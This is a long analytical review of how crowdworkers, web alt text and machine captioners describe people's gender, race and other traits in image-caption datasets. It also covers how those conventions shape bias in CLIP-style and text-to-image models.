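Workers seldom mentioned race. van Miltenburg examined 697 Flickr30K photographs with "baby" in their captions and found 504 white, 66 Asian and 36 Black babies. By his counts, workers marked race or ethnicity in about 1% of the photographs of white babies, 5% of those of Asian babies and 11% of those of Black babies. These percentages represent only twelve photographs, and the Asian count includes captions that marked the mother instead of the baby.

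The comparison across languages found the same imbalance among people of all ages. Dutch and German workers called someone white only when contrasting them with a person of another ethnicity in the same picture. The English captions had just five exceptions. Workers may also have indicated whiteness indirectly, with words such as "blonde".

In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) searched COCO's training captions for racial terms. They estimate that workers used one for 0.03% of the people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black, which is 18 times as often. In about a quarter of the cases where a worker called someone white, the caption also mentioned a person of another race. Even the higher rate is only about one in 185 people, so a model that copied COCO faithfully would almost never use racial terms. It might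 occasionally produce offensive language, because the researchers also found 1,691 instances of profane language, including racist, homophobic and sexist slurs.

*How Do We Talk About Other People?* (Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) used 597 portraits of people who had reported their own gender and race. Everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and faces the camera with a neutral expression against a white background, whereas in ordinary photographs, people of different races may also differ in clothing, setting and activity. Workers in the United States and India described the "content" of each portrait in ten tags of one or two words.

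Race came up much more often when workers had ten tags to fill. Among US workers, the shares of descriptions with at least one tag about race, ethnicity, nationality or religion were as follows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 58% | 62% |
| Black | 42% | 40% |
| Latino or Latina | 31% | 39% |
| White | 39% | 28% |

Asian people were clearly tagged more often, including by workers in India. The difference between Black and white people was much smaller than in COCO, and with both countries combined it was statistically reliable only for Black men. Nearly two in five descriptions of white men contained such a tag, so white people were hardly an unmarked default here.

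The groups differed more at the start of the list. US workers used their first tag for race in 15% of descriptions of Asian men and 5% of those of white men. A one-sentence caption has room for only the first few things a worker thinks of, which may partly explain why workers mention race so unevenly in captions.

### Gender comes first

Workers began with gender far more often than with race. In the portrait study, the first tag indicated gender in 53% of the Indian descriptions and 56% of the American ones, but race in 6% and 7%. In the comparison across languages, 760 of the 5,070 English captions began with "A man" and 367 with "A woman", together more than a fifth.

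It is harder to say how often workers had good grounds for the gender they wrote. *Men Also Like Shopping* had used the words in COCO captions to sort 5,413 photographs into those of men and those of women. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky had new workers label the people by looking at the photographs. The new labels agreed with the old ones for 66.3% of the photographs and contradicted them for 1.4%. The remaining 32.3% got no reliable single gender label, because the person was too small or unclear or the picture showed several people of different genders. So captions probably named a gender without good grounds in many of these photographs, though in fewer than a third. The new workers contradicted one another most often about children, people with obscured faces and people who didn't match gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair.

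The other words that workers used for people varied widely. In the 2018 study, van Miltenburg and colleagues found 19,634 distinct phrases for people in Flickr30K. They selected those ending in words such as "man" or "girl", removed errors and duplicates, and sorted most of the remaining 3,401 by hand into 20 categories. Some categories, such as hair, clothing and height, are mostly observable. Ethnicity, religion and ability are identity labels. Mood, occupation and social group, which includes "homeless" and "unemployed", usually have to be inferred. The taxonomy shows what workers mentioned but not how often. The researchers thought that automatic descriptions of religion, weight or social group would probably do more harm than good.

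Captioning systems of the time reproduced little of this range. *How do image description systems describe people?* (van Miltenburg, 2020) extended the taxonomy to 40 categories of modifier, such as age or mood, and applied it to captions that nine systems trained on COCO had generated for the same 40,504 photographs. Seven of the nine used five categories or fewer, and none used more than 13. On average, the systems added a modifier to only about one in ten mentions of people, though all nine used gendered nouns.

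This is what one would expect from systems that favour the most likely word. The system that used 13 categories was trained with a method meant to make its captions more human-like. It was the only one to mention ethnicity, and only for Asian people. When systems did add modifiers, they used words about attractiveness almost entirely for women and children, and gave hair colour only for women. The counts are approximate because the software sometimes misread a phrase, such as taking "a small family" as a description of someone's build.

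A captioning system can also use a rare word where it doesn't belong. Zhao and colleagues tested six systems and found racial or cultural terms in 14 captions, all from one system. For ten of them, the human captions of the same photograph had no such term. For instance, the system called people at a horse-and-carriage ride "indians" when the human caption had only "people".

### Similar scenes, different words

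Captions can be biased without using racial terms. To look for subtler differences, Zhao and colleagues masked the people in COCO photographs and paired pictures of lighter- and darker-skinned people in similar surroundings. They kept the closest 40% of pairs, a total of 876 photographs.

Captions of the lighter-skinned people were slightly more positive, averaging 0.073 against 0.059 on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers then trained a classifier to guess a person's skin-tone group from which common words appeared in the caption, leaving out racial terms. It scored 0.62 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For captions from the six systems, the scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.68. One word that helped distinguish the groups was "road", which one system used more for darker-skinned people in scenes similar to those where it wrote "street" for lighter-skinned people.

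These differences are small and hard to interpret. The masking hid faces and clothes, so the matched pairs could still differ in both. A worker who wrote a more cheerful caption may have been looking at a more cheerful person.

### Instructions, context or habit?

One explanation for this is that the instructions were too vague, so Zhao and colleagues suggest telling workers not to label gender or use racial descriptors. Instructions can change what people write, as they did in Kamath and colleagues' experiment, but Flickr30K's workers made unfounded assumptions even after being told not to.

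A likely reason is that some rules are easier to follow than others. A worker can check a sentence for a name or a past event, but someone who writes "mother" under a picture of a woman with a baby may not notice having assumed anything. If that is right, a specific rule like "do not state gender" should work better than "do not make assumptions". The builders of a Japanese corpus tried something like this when they banned the expressions "foreign" and "overseas", which their workers kept using for things in COCO's mostly Western photographs.

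A second explanation is that workers lacked context. *The Task Matters* (Ilinykh, Zarrieß and Schlangen, 2018) argues that captions collected without a task are likely to cause problems when a description has to serve one. Workers who don't know what a description is for may also fill it with whatever they can think of. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest that some workers mention ethnicity because the picture is dull and they fear that the person paying them will reject an overly general caption.

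The portraits give some support to this idea. Tags about traits, moods or the worker's own judgments made up 3% to 5% of first tags, but by the tenth tag, about half the descriptions contained at least one. Workers wrote tags such as "happy" and "calm" for people with neutral expressions. Short length limits can encourage interpretation in alt text, but here a long list seems to have done the same, because workers ran out of things to observe.

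But more context does not always help. In *Social Cues, Social Biases* (Otterbacher, 2018), workers described twelve stock photographs showing Black and white men and women as smiling bartenders, firefighters and police officers. Some workers received only a vague task. Others also saw three supposedly popular tags, "smile", "strong" and "clever", as a hint about the kind of description wanted. Otterbacher analysed 1,260 descriptions by white native English speakers.

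The experiment tested a theory from social psychology, which predicts that we describe people who fit our expectations in abstract terms, such as "professional", and people who don't in concrete detail. With the vague task, the clearest difference was that workers used more subjective words for white bartenders than for Black ones. With the tags, they also used more subjective words for men than for women among the bartenders and firefighters. In the same two occupations, they mentioned character or mood more often for white people than for Black people. Concrete descriptions are better by the museums' standards, but a model trained on such data could learn to describe the character of white men and only the clothes of everyone else.

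The tags were mostly subjective, so some workers may have copied their style. Otterbacher points out that copying alone would have affected all the photographs equally, but the effect differed between photographs. Still, the experiment tested one particular hint, and telling workers that a blind reader wants to know what a stranger looks like might have a different effect.

The third explanation is that this is how people ordinarily describe one another. The similar results in three languages and the uneven tags on uniform portraits support this. But the Dutch and German studies reused the Flickr30K task, so they can't show whether the results come from habit or from the instructions. They also took place in countries where, as in the United States, most people are white.

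Workers probably make these guesses out of habit, and the instructions help determine how many of the guesses end up in the corpus. The most direct test would be to give different workers different rules about gender or race for the same photographs, but none of these studies did that.

### Old captions in new tests

COCO and Flickr30K are more than a decade old, but developers still test models on both. The SigLIP 2 report of 2025, for example, includes scores for matching pictures with captions from the two corpora. Developers have also used COCO captions in later training data. LLaVA's developers gave them to GPT-4 to write example conversations from them. Gurari and colleagues launched VizWiz-Captions with a public contest for captioning systems, but the dataset has no faces, so it is a poor test of how a model describes people.

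When a test compares a model's caption with those of crowdworkers, the workers' conventions become the correct answer. BLEU, one of the measures on COCO's scoring server, counts how many of the model's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also appear in the human captions. Suppose the only human caption is "A man speaks into a microphone at a protest", and the model writes the same sentence with "person" instead of "man". Its score is

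$$\left(\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{6}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{7}\cdot\frac{4}{6}\right)^{1/4}\approx 0.75$$

An exact copy would score 1, so the neutral word lowers the model's score by a quarter, even if nobody could tell the speaker's gender from the picture. The score would not drop if another worker had written "A person speaks into a microphone".

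## What do web captions say about people, and how much do models learn from them?

COCO has about a million captions, while CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Paying people to write that many would be impractical, so the builders of large corpora collect text that is already on the web. The people who wrote that text had no shared instructions. Some wrote alt text for blind readers, but others wanted to report the news, sell a jacket or rank higher in search engines, which also use alt text.

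### From web page to training pair

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team built the corpus of that name. Their software searched the archived pages for images with alt text and downloaded them. It dropped alt text shorter than five characters, image files smaller than five kilobytes, and duplicates. CLIP then turned each image and its text into vectors, and the software dropped pairs whose cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors align, was below 0.3. The team chose this threshold by inspecting examples. About 413 million pairs passed, and their text went into the corpus unedited, including names.

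According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI built CLIP's own corpus differently, by searching for image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs per query. OpenAI never released that corpus, so researchers who want to reproduce CLIP mostly use LAION's datasets, the largest of which has 5.85 billion pairs. CommonPool, which the DataComp project released in 2023, has 12.8 billion pairs before any filtering with CLIP.

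Much of the web's alt text is nothing like what the guidelines recommend. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, in which about 22% of images had no alt text and about 11% of the rest had useless text, such as the word "blank". Filtering with CLIP removes a lot of this. But CLIP itself learned from captions, so even though LAION's text is unedited, its selection favours the kinds of captions CLIP had already learned to match with images.

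### How Justin Timberlake became "pop artist"

Google took a stricter approach with *Conceptual Captions* (Sharma, Ding and colleagues, 2018), a corpus of 3.3 million image-text pairs from about a billion English web pages. Its filters rejected alt text that lacked an article or a preposition, or that had very positive or very negative sentiment. They also rejected a pair if none of the words in the text matched the labels that an image classifier gave the picture.

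The software then rewrote what was left. It looked up each name in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, and replaced the name with a type. It also removed dates, numbers, many locations, and modifiers such as "Pakistani". The last example in the table comes from the blog post announcing the corpus, also titled *Conceptual Captions* (Sharma and Soricut, 2018).

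| Original alt text | Caption in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Justin Timberlake performing at a named festival in Tennessee | "pop artist performs at the festival in a city" |
| A Pakistani worker clearing debris from a named hotel | "a worker helps to clear the debris" |
| Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart at a film premiere in France | "actors attend the premiere at festival" |
| Two sculptures by the artist Duncan McKellar in Bristol | "sculptures by person adorn trees outside the derelict offices" |
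| Priyanka Chopra, a former Miss World, on the red carpet | "actor on the red carpet" |

Sharma and colleagues rewrote the alt text because models can't learn names well from pictures, not for privacy or fairness. A model they trained on unedited alt text captioned a photo of the Australian singer Jimmy Barnes performing in Sydney as Justin Bieber performing at the Billboard Music Awards.

A model trained on the rewritten captions no longer generates made-up names, but it still has to infer occupations. "Pop artist" is true of Timberlake, but a picture of a man with a microphone doesn't show whether he sings for a living. Van Miltenburg found this type of ungrounded inference, about "status or occupation", in Flickr30K. Inferring a role can also help. For one picture, models trained on COCO produced "a group of men", while models trained on Conceptual Captions produced "graduates", which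 is more informative and leaves gender out.

Raters also preferred captions from models trained on the newer dataset, Conceptual Captions. On Flickr photographs, at least two of three raters approved 50.6% of the captions from the best of these models, against 36.2% for the same design trained on COCO. Automatic measures, which compare a model's caption with those of crowdworkers, gave the COCO-trained model higher scores.

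Replacing names also removes a clue to gender, since "actor" covers Ford, Flockhart and Chopra. But the rules target names, so other words about identity can remain. For example, one sample caption on Hugging Face's *conceptual captions* page begins "racecar driver steers his car". The invented news caption about "Disabled activist Robin Hale, 58" would lose the name and age but probably keep "disabled". The types can also be odd. Another sample caption uses "pop artist" for a man identified as "actor Kevin McHale" in the image's web address.

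### News, stock photos and shopping

Hong and colleagues tested which web pages pass the filter by taking a random sample of 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and keeping the 30% that CLIP scored highest. Shopping sites were among the most common sources before filtering. The individual sites that passed most often were largely shopping and stock-photo sites, and stock photos as a category passed 20 percentage points more often than the next category. Popular American and British news sites also passed more often than average, though news and media sites as a whole passed slightly less often.

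Shopping captions mostly describe the goods. Hong and colleagues left "white" and "black" out of their analysis of identity terms because the words so often referred to clothing. A vision-language model trained on these captions therefore gets many pictures of people paired with the word "black", but mostly learns to associate it with the colour of a garment. It probably learns little about the person wearing the garment, because a shop has no reason to describe the wearer's hair or face.

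Stock photo captions contribute themes such as courage, and filtering increases the share of these captions in the corpus. News captions contribute names and identity labels, but the model gets only the pairing of a face with a religion, not how the reporter knew the person's religion.

Filtering also affects who appears in the corpus. Among pictures with a single face, an automatic classifier labelled 42% more as male than as female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Text with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than text with other identity terms. Text containing "person" was more likely to pass if it also had words for men than if it had words for women. These differences mean that a corpus of unedited captions isn't a neutral sample of how the web describes people. They don't prove that CLIP disfavours a group, because some groups may appear more often on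 sites with poor alt text.

### What the audits found

In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe examined LAION-400M soon after its release and found image-text pairs involving rape and pornography, along with malign stereotypes and racist slurs. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), an audit by Birhane and other colleagues, found a significant amount of hateful content in both LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, the English part of its much larger successor. The successor went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and LAION released a version without the known links to such material the following August.

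A later audit, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), searched a random thousandth of CommonPool for personal information. About 113,000 of the 12.8 million image-text pairs in the sample, or just under 1%, mentioned a celebrity. Donald Trump came up more than twice as often as anyone else.

The researchers also used software to flag names that appeared with words for race, religion or sexual orientation. They confirmed by hand 142 pairs that gave a person's full name and described that person with such a term. If the sample is typical, the whole pool has about 142,000 such pairs. This is a minimum, since the search covered only English and a short list of terms. News sites supplied 36% of the examples about religion, 36% of those about sexual orientation and 17% of those about race.

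In one example, whose details the researchers changed to protect those involved, a photograph of a couple had a caption naming a high school student at a queer event. The student had given the photograph to a news site for an article and had agreed to the label's use there. The label was presumably accurate, but training on this image and caption teaches a model to connect two people's appearance with their sexual orientation.

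CommonPool's download software blurs faces by default, but the audit estimated that it misses at least 100 million images with real faces. Blurring may not achieve much anyway, since CommonPool's builders found that models trained on the blurred images could still classify race and gender better than chance. The models either learned from the missed faces or used clothes, hair and surroundings.

### Labelling 200 million people

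Early audits found harmful captions, but without labels for the people in the pictures, nobody could count which groups appeared with which words across a whole corpus. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provided such labels for the 376 million image-caption pairs the researchers could download. They used a detector to draw a box around each person it found, then dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images, and a model wrote a caption for each person. In a check of 200 images, a human annotator judged the boxes correct in 82.5%.

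To label perceived gender, the researchers had three vision-language models label three million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". They then selected 100,000 boxes, 25,000 for each label. All three models agreed on these, except for about a quarter of the "mixed" boxes, where only two did. The researchers used most of the selected boxes to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled everyone. The classifier matched the models' labels 97.2% of the time on boxes not used in training. It also scored 95% on pictures from Conceptual Captions that Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had annotated for *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*.

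To label perceived race and ethnicity, the researchers added a step. For each of seven categories, such as Black, East Asian and Middle Eastern, they found images whose alt text contained a related country or term. The three models labelled a million boxes per category, and the researchers kept those where all three labels matched the category they had searched for. The classifier trained on these boxes, with "unclear" as an eighth option, reached 87.4% accuracy.

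Two people then labelled 648 of the images. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For race and ethnicity, kappa was 0.654 between the two people and 0.638, on average, between a person and the classifier. So the classifier disagreed with people about as much as they disagreed with each other. This shows that it imitates human perception fairly well, but there is often no single perceived race for it to match, because people frequently disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

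The classifier never labeled someone "male" whom human annotators had labeled "female", or vice versa. But it sometimes relied on clothing to assign a gender to a mostly hidden person whom the annotators had marked "unclear". Crowdworkers showed the same habit in COCO.

About 42% of the boxes contained men and 35% women. For race and ethnicity, more than half were "unclear", 28% were White, and the next largest group, Black people, was about a quarter as large as the White group. Girrbach and colleagues say that the surplus of men explains why CLIP treats men as the default. It may contribute, but the gap between 42% and 35% is not large, and the count alone doesn't show how it affects CLIP.

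### Crime words and negative captions

The researchers next searched the alt text for 63 words related to crime and compared the people in the matching pictures with those in the corpus as a whole. Men's share was 57% higher in the matching pictures. The share of people perceived as Black was 51% higher, and the share perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times as large. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower.

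The captions did not necessarily call these people criminals. The list has "thug" and "terrorist", but also "prosecution", "warrant" and "corruption", which could appear with a picture of a lawyer or a minister. It also has "battery", which presumably turns up in many shopping captions. A model that learns by matching pictures with text may pick up the association with crime anyway, because the training objective doesn't distinguish between a suspect and a prosecutor.

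Sentiment shows a similar pattern. The researchers scored the alt text with VADER, a tool that rates how positive or negative a text is, and ignored neutral text. Captions were negative for 33% of the pictures of men and 21% of the pictures of women. The figure was highest for people perceived as Middle Eastern, at 40%. A negative caption may report a war or a disaster without expressing hostility to the people shown. Conceptual Captions excluded strongly negative text, so a model trained on it would presumably get fewer negative captions.

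The results for Middle Eastern people are less certain than those for men. The classifier learned that category from pictures whose alt text mentioned a related country or term, and many of those pictures may have come from news about conflict. If it learned to associate uniforms or weapons with the category, it would label too many people in pictures of conflict as Middle Eastern, and the link between Middle Eastern people and crime words would look stronger than it is.

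### What "60-70% of gender bias" means

Girrbach and colleagues then tested how well the corpus predicts what models learn. They used two published lists of words for social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept the words that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M.

For each word $c$, they found the captions that contained it and kept those whose pictures showed only men or only women. The word's lean in the data is the share of these pictures that show women,

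$$f(c)=\frac{N_F(c)}{N_F(c)+N_M(c)}$$

where $N_F$ and $N_M$ are the numbers of pictures of women and of men. If "sailor" appeared with 60 pictures of women and 240 of men, its lean would be 0.2.

They measured the same word's lean in CLIP models that had trained on LAION-400M. They took the cosine similarity between the word's vector and the vector of each picture in a set of women and a set of men, and compared the averages:

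$$d(c)=\frac{\bar s_F(c)-\bar s_M(c)}{\mathrm{SD}(c)}$$

Here $\bar s_F(c)$ and $\bar s_M(c)$ are the word's average similarities to the pictures of women and of men. Dividing by $\mathrm{SD}(c)$, the standard deviation of those similarities across all the pictures, puts the words on a common scale. A positive $d$ means that CLIP places the word closer to women than to men, and a negative $d$ means the reverse.

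Stable Diffusion makes pictures from text, so it needed a different measure. For each word, the researchers gave two versions of the model a prompt such as "A picture of a sailor". They stopped when they had 100 pictures that each showed one person whose gender another model could label, or after 500 attempts. The word's lean was the share of qualifying pictures that showed women.

Finally, they drew the best straight line through the points, with one point per word, the data's lean on one axis and the model's on the other. For CLIP, the line predicts $\hat d(c)=a+b\,f(c)$, and the quality of the fit is

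$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c\left(d(c)-\hat d(c)\right)^2}{\sum_c\left(d(c)-\bar d\right)^2}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average over all words. $R^2$ is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average does.

The headline claim that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60-70% of gender bias comes from the results with the longer list of words. For one CLIP model, $R^2$ was 0.71 when the pictures of men and women came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. The fit was worse with the other list, which has more adjectives and other general words that often appear in captions without people.

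The data predict 60-70% of the variation between words in how strongly the model associates them with men or women. This percentage doesn't measure how biased the model is overall. Suppose women appear in 80% of the pictures for "nurse", 50% for "client" and 20% for "sailor". A model that drew women 80%, 50% and 20% of the time would have an $R^2$ of 1. So would a model that exaggerated the differences and drew them 95%, 50% and 5% of the time, or one that drew too few women for every word, at 60%, 30% and 0%. The slope of the fitted line accounts for the exaggeration and its height accounts for the shortfall, so neither error lowers $R^2$.

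### Did the captions cause it?

A CLIP model trained from scratch on LAION-400M has no other source of information about sailors, so its associations must come from that corpus, but they may not come from what the researchers counted. "Sailor" also appears near words such as "captain" and "navy", which have skewed associations of their own, so changing only the pictures for "sailor" might not change the model much. The counts also predicted Stable Diffusion's behaviour about as well as CLIP's, even though Stable Diffusion trained on parts of LAION-5B rather than on LAION-400M. The counts may therefore reflect a pattern common to the whole web.

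Models also produced the labels on both sides of the comparison. InternVL3-2B, one of the three models that labelled the training examples for the gender classifier, also labelled the pictures from Stable Diffusion. If it tends to label anyone in a hard hat as a man, "builder" will look more male in both the data and the output, which inflates the correlation. Random labelling errors would weaken it. The CLIP result of 0.64 probably used the pictures annotated by Garcia and colleagues. If so, shared errors are less of a worry for that result, because people labelled those pictures.

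The data leave 30-40% of the variation unexplained. Fitting curves instead of straight lines raised $R^2$ by only one to three points. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect associations between words account for some of the rest, and that models may also amplify what they learn. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who weren't perceived as white. A stronger test would be to train two models on corpora that differ only in how often certain words appear with women, and see whether the models differ in the same way.

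The result is also limited evidence about how writers describe people, because the count takes gender from the picture and only requires the caption to contain the word "sailor". The caption "a sailor on deck" under a picture of a man still strengthens the link between sailors and men, even though it avoids the word "man". Neutral captions would not remove this kind of bias as long as most of the photographed sailors were men. These tests also don't show what a model writes about a sailor in a photograph, since one measured distances between vectors and the other made new pictures.

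### More data or different data?

If the composition of a corpus matters this much, a bigger corpus of the same kind shouldn't help much. The largest comparison so far broadly supports this. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis and Kompatsiaris (2026) tested whether 194 models still get the right answer when a misleading cue is present. The correlation between a model's size and its score was 0.68 on ImageNet, an ordinary test of image recognition. It fell to 0.48 on a test using celebrity photos with one misleading cue, and to 0.05 on a test using car pictures with several misleading cues. The size and quality of the training data predicted scores more consistently, and curated corpora improved results by up to 25% over uncurated ones of similar size.

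In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) also found that the choice of corpus mattered most. They tested how strongly 131 CLIP models associated different groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. Neither model size nor corpus size had a significant effect. But here the carefully filtered corpora did worse. Models trained on a corpus that a neural network had filtered for quality showed the most bias, 0.61 standard deviations more than models trained on Conceptual 12M. Models trained on LAION showed 0.33 more than the same baseline. Conceptual 12M is a larger relative of Conceptual Captions that replaces names with "person".

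The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one measured accuracy on the group of pictures that a model handles worst and the other measured associations. A filter that selects clear, well-matched captions could improve that accuracy while also strengthening associations. Ghate and colleagues' figure is also hard to interpret because it pools all 26 tests, eight of which compared flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons. A better model should reflect the fact that people find flowers more pleasant than insects, so some of the extra "bias" may be better learning. The researchers suspect that replacing names helped Conceptual 12M, but they didn't test this separately.

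There is less evidence about other languages. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) report in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* that multilingual versions of CLIP have stronger gender bias than English-only ones. But the figures in the study's text and tables don't always match. One model's score for linking gender with crime in English is 2.58 in the text but 0.07 in the full table. The table's figure is lower than the scores of both of OpenAI's English-only models on the same pictures.

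### When a model seems to exaggerate

Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than its training data. The 2017 study of cooking pictures found it in a system that labelled photographs. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) tested for it in Stable Diffusion by comparing the pictures the model made for various occupations with the training pictures whose captions mentioned those occupations. In an initial comparison, the model appeared to amplify gender imbalances by 12.57% on average.

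According to the study, some of the apparent amplification could come from differences between the captions and the prompts. The prompts were deliberately vague, while the captions often had more detail, including words that indicated gender.

The way people write captions could make a model seem to exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training pictures. Suppose a corpus has 100 pictures of mechanics, 80 of men and 20 of women. Writers tend to mention what they don't expect, so they write "female mechanic" for 15 of the women and "mechanic" for everyone else. Of the 85 pictures captioned "mechanic", 80 show men, which is 94%. A model that learned this perfectly would draw men 94% of the time when asked for "a mechanic". That is more than the 80% in the pictures, but the model would only have learned how writers use the word. If the writers had left gender out of all 100 captions, the model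 would draw men 80% of the time.

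## Do human conventions still matter when machines write the captions?

People wrote the captions in COCO and LAION-400M, but developers of newer models often use another vision-language model to write captions. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, raw web captions tend to be short and noisy, and to describe a picture's context more than its content. A shop might caption a photograph "New for spring", which suits the page but doesn't describe the coat or the person wearing it.

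*RICO* (2025) credits DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator, with popularizing synthetic captions. They had become the industry standard by 2026, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era*. Recent model reports support this. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model specifically to rewrite web captions. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes keeping web captions that CLIP rated a very close match to their images and using several models to recaption other images. *Youtu-VL* (2026) describes a captioning model trained to add background knowledge. Companies seldom publish how they train their leading closed models, so it is unclear how much synthetic text those models learn from.

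Synthetic captions can make better training data. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025), models trained on 100 million of them significantly outperformed models trained on the original alt text. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), synthetic captions improved retrieval (finding the right item for a text) but made video classification worse. The researchers suspected repetitive phrasing and had a language model rewrite the captions "vividly". That may fix the repetition, but it also encourages the kind of interpretation that DubBot's alt-text advice warns against.

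### From prompt to training data

In *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) published their whole process, including the prompts. They collected about 100 million images from Flickr and Wikimedia for training image generators. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, removed about 0.3% of the images for poor quality and 0.35% as unsafe. It then captioned the rest using one of four prompts, each for a different caption length.

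Parts of these prompts closely resemble the instructions for crowdworkers. Like COCO's instructions, the prompt for short captions limits how a caption can begin, requiring it to start with the one to three most important subjects. The prompt for long captions tells the model to imagine describing the scene over the phone, as the VizWiz-Captions instructions suggested to workers. Human conventions therefore reach synthetic captions partly because developers write them into the prompt.

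GPIC's prompts are stricter about guessing, and all four include the words "Do NOT guess". If an action isn't clearly verifiable, the long prompt calls for a description of the body instead. But none of the prompts mentions gender, race, age or disability, so the model has to decide whether "man" is a guess.

To choose a captioning model, Chandrasegaran and colleagues had annotators correct model-written captions of 1,520 images. A judge model then compared each candidate's captions with the corrected ones. It scored the overall summary, counting, spatial relations, attributes and visible text, but had no separate score for assumptions about people. In one published example, the annotator changed "Five female volleyball players" to "Seven female volleyball players". In another, the annotator corrected a baseball player's position from first base to third but kept "him" for the batter. The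 gender words may well be right in both captions. But annotators who start from a model's draft are likely to keep its wording unless they see an error, and the judge model then uses that wording as the human standard.

The last step is to train a new model to predict the captioning model's words. One model's default style of description can thus become the next model's training data. *MONET* (2026), a corpus for text-to-image models, deliberately collected captions in four models' default styles by giving the models minimal prompts, two of which were just "Describe this image".

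Human captions can still influence machine-written ones indirectly. GPIC's captions come from a Qwen3-VL model. The Qwen3-VL models learned from captions that a Qwen2.5-VL model had rewritten with the original web text as input. A model that rewrites captions this way could keep a name or an age that the picture doesn't show.

The Qwen team also removed images whose new captions were too similar to one another. If the rewriter describes many different people as "a person working at a laptop", this step could delete most of their pictures. The team writes that the method preserves visual diversity, and it added underrepresented kinds of images. How well this protects variety among people depends on which differences the captions mention.

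### What newer human writers were told

Some developers still pay people to describe images, now at much greater length. To build the PixMo dataset, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (*Molmo and PixMo*, 2024) asked annotators to speak about each image for at least 60 or 90 seconds, because written captions tended to cover only a few salient things. The recordings also proved that nobody had pasted in a chatbot's answer. The finished captions for 712,000 images average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO.

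The annotators answered seven questions about the first impression, objects, text, positions, "subtle details", background and style, none of which mentions people. A text-only language model then turned the transcripts into captions, removing traces of speech and evening out the style. If an annotator said "a guy, I think, maybe fifty", the model could easily write "a middle-aged man" and leave out the doubt. Deitke and colleagues also trained on the raw transcripts, where the doubt would remain.

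Deitke and colleagues found that a model trained on GPT-4o's captions of the same images also performed strongly on their tests. Those tests cover skills such as counting and reading charts, so they give developers little reason to prefer human descriptions of people. *Molmo2* (2026) still lists PixMo's captions among its training data. *DenseAnnotate* (2025) extends the spoken method to several languages and cultures, which could help show whose conventions the captions follow.

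*DOCCI* (2024) is less useful for this question. Its annotators described 14,847 photographs using a list of features such as objects, counts and lighting, with no rule about people. The photographer, Jason Baldridge, left out faces and included people mostly as hands, shadows or statues.

The guidelines in *ImageInWords* (2024) cover people in by far the most detail. Annotators should be respectful and not "try to guess" people's "gender, identity, ancestry", sexuality or religion. They should describe clothing, gaze, scars, tattoos and any wheelchair or cane. This is close to the museums' approach, but annotators should also describe the "overall mood or feeling of the image", so remarks on mood are partly a human convention too.

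The guidelines make an exception for jobs with gender stereotypes, such as nurse or construction worker, where annotators should state the person's gender if they can clearly deduce it. This could prevent the problem in the invented mechanics example, because annotators would state the men's gender as well as the women's. But it also means annotators would label gender from appearance more often, in pictures where a stereotype might influence their guess.

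Another rule writes reporting bias into the instructions. Annotators needn't mention that a car has four doors, because readers assume it, but should mention a door of a different colour. The rule is about objects, but annotators could easily apply it to people too.

### A judge with rules about people

To generate captions for LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues drew a red frame around each detected person and asked a model to describe that person's appearance, activity and surroundings. They instructed it to give "objective details" and avoid "subjective or emotional descriptions".

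Four models captioned the same 500 framed people. GPT-5.1 judged the captions in pairs alongside the image, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. One instruction was "Treat unverifiable inferences as hallucinations", with an exception for inferences clearly supported by visible text or symbols. The instructions gave a person's name, job, age, nationality, emotions and life story as examples of unverifiable claims, along with medical and moral judgments.

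As a rule for describing people, this is in some ways stricter than the museums' rules. Cooper Hewitt allows "older person", but the judge should penalize an age that nothing in the picture confirms. The phrase "angry older man" would contain at least two errors in a caption for the invented protest photograph. The judge's list doesn't mention gender or race, so "man" might pass.

| Instructions | Gender and race | Actions | Mood or emotion |
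|---|---|---|---|
| PixMo questions | No rule | No rule | No rule |
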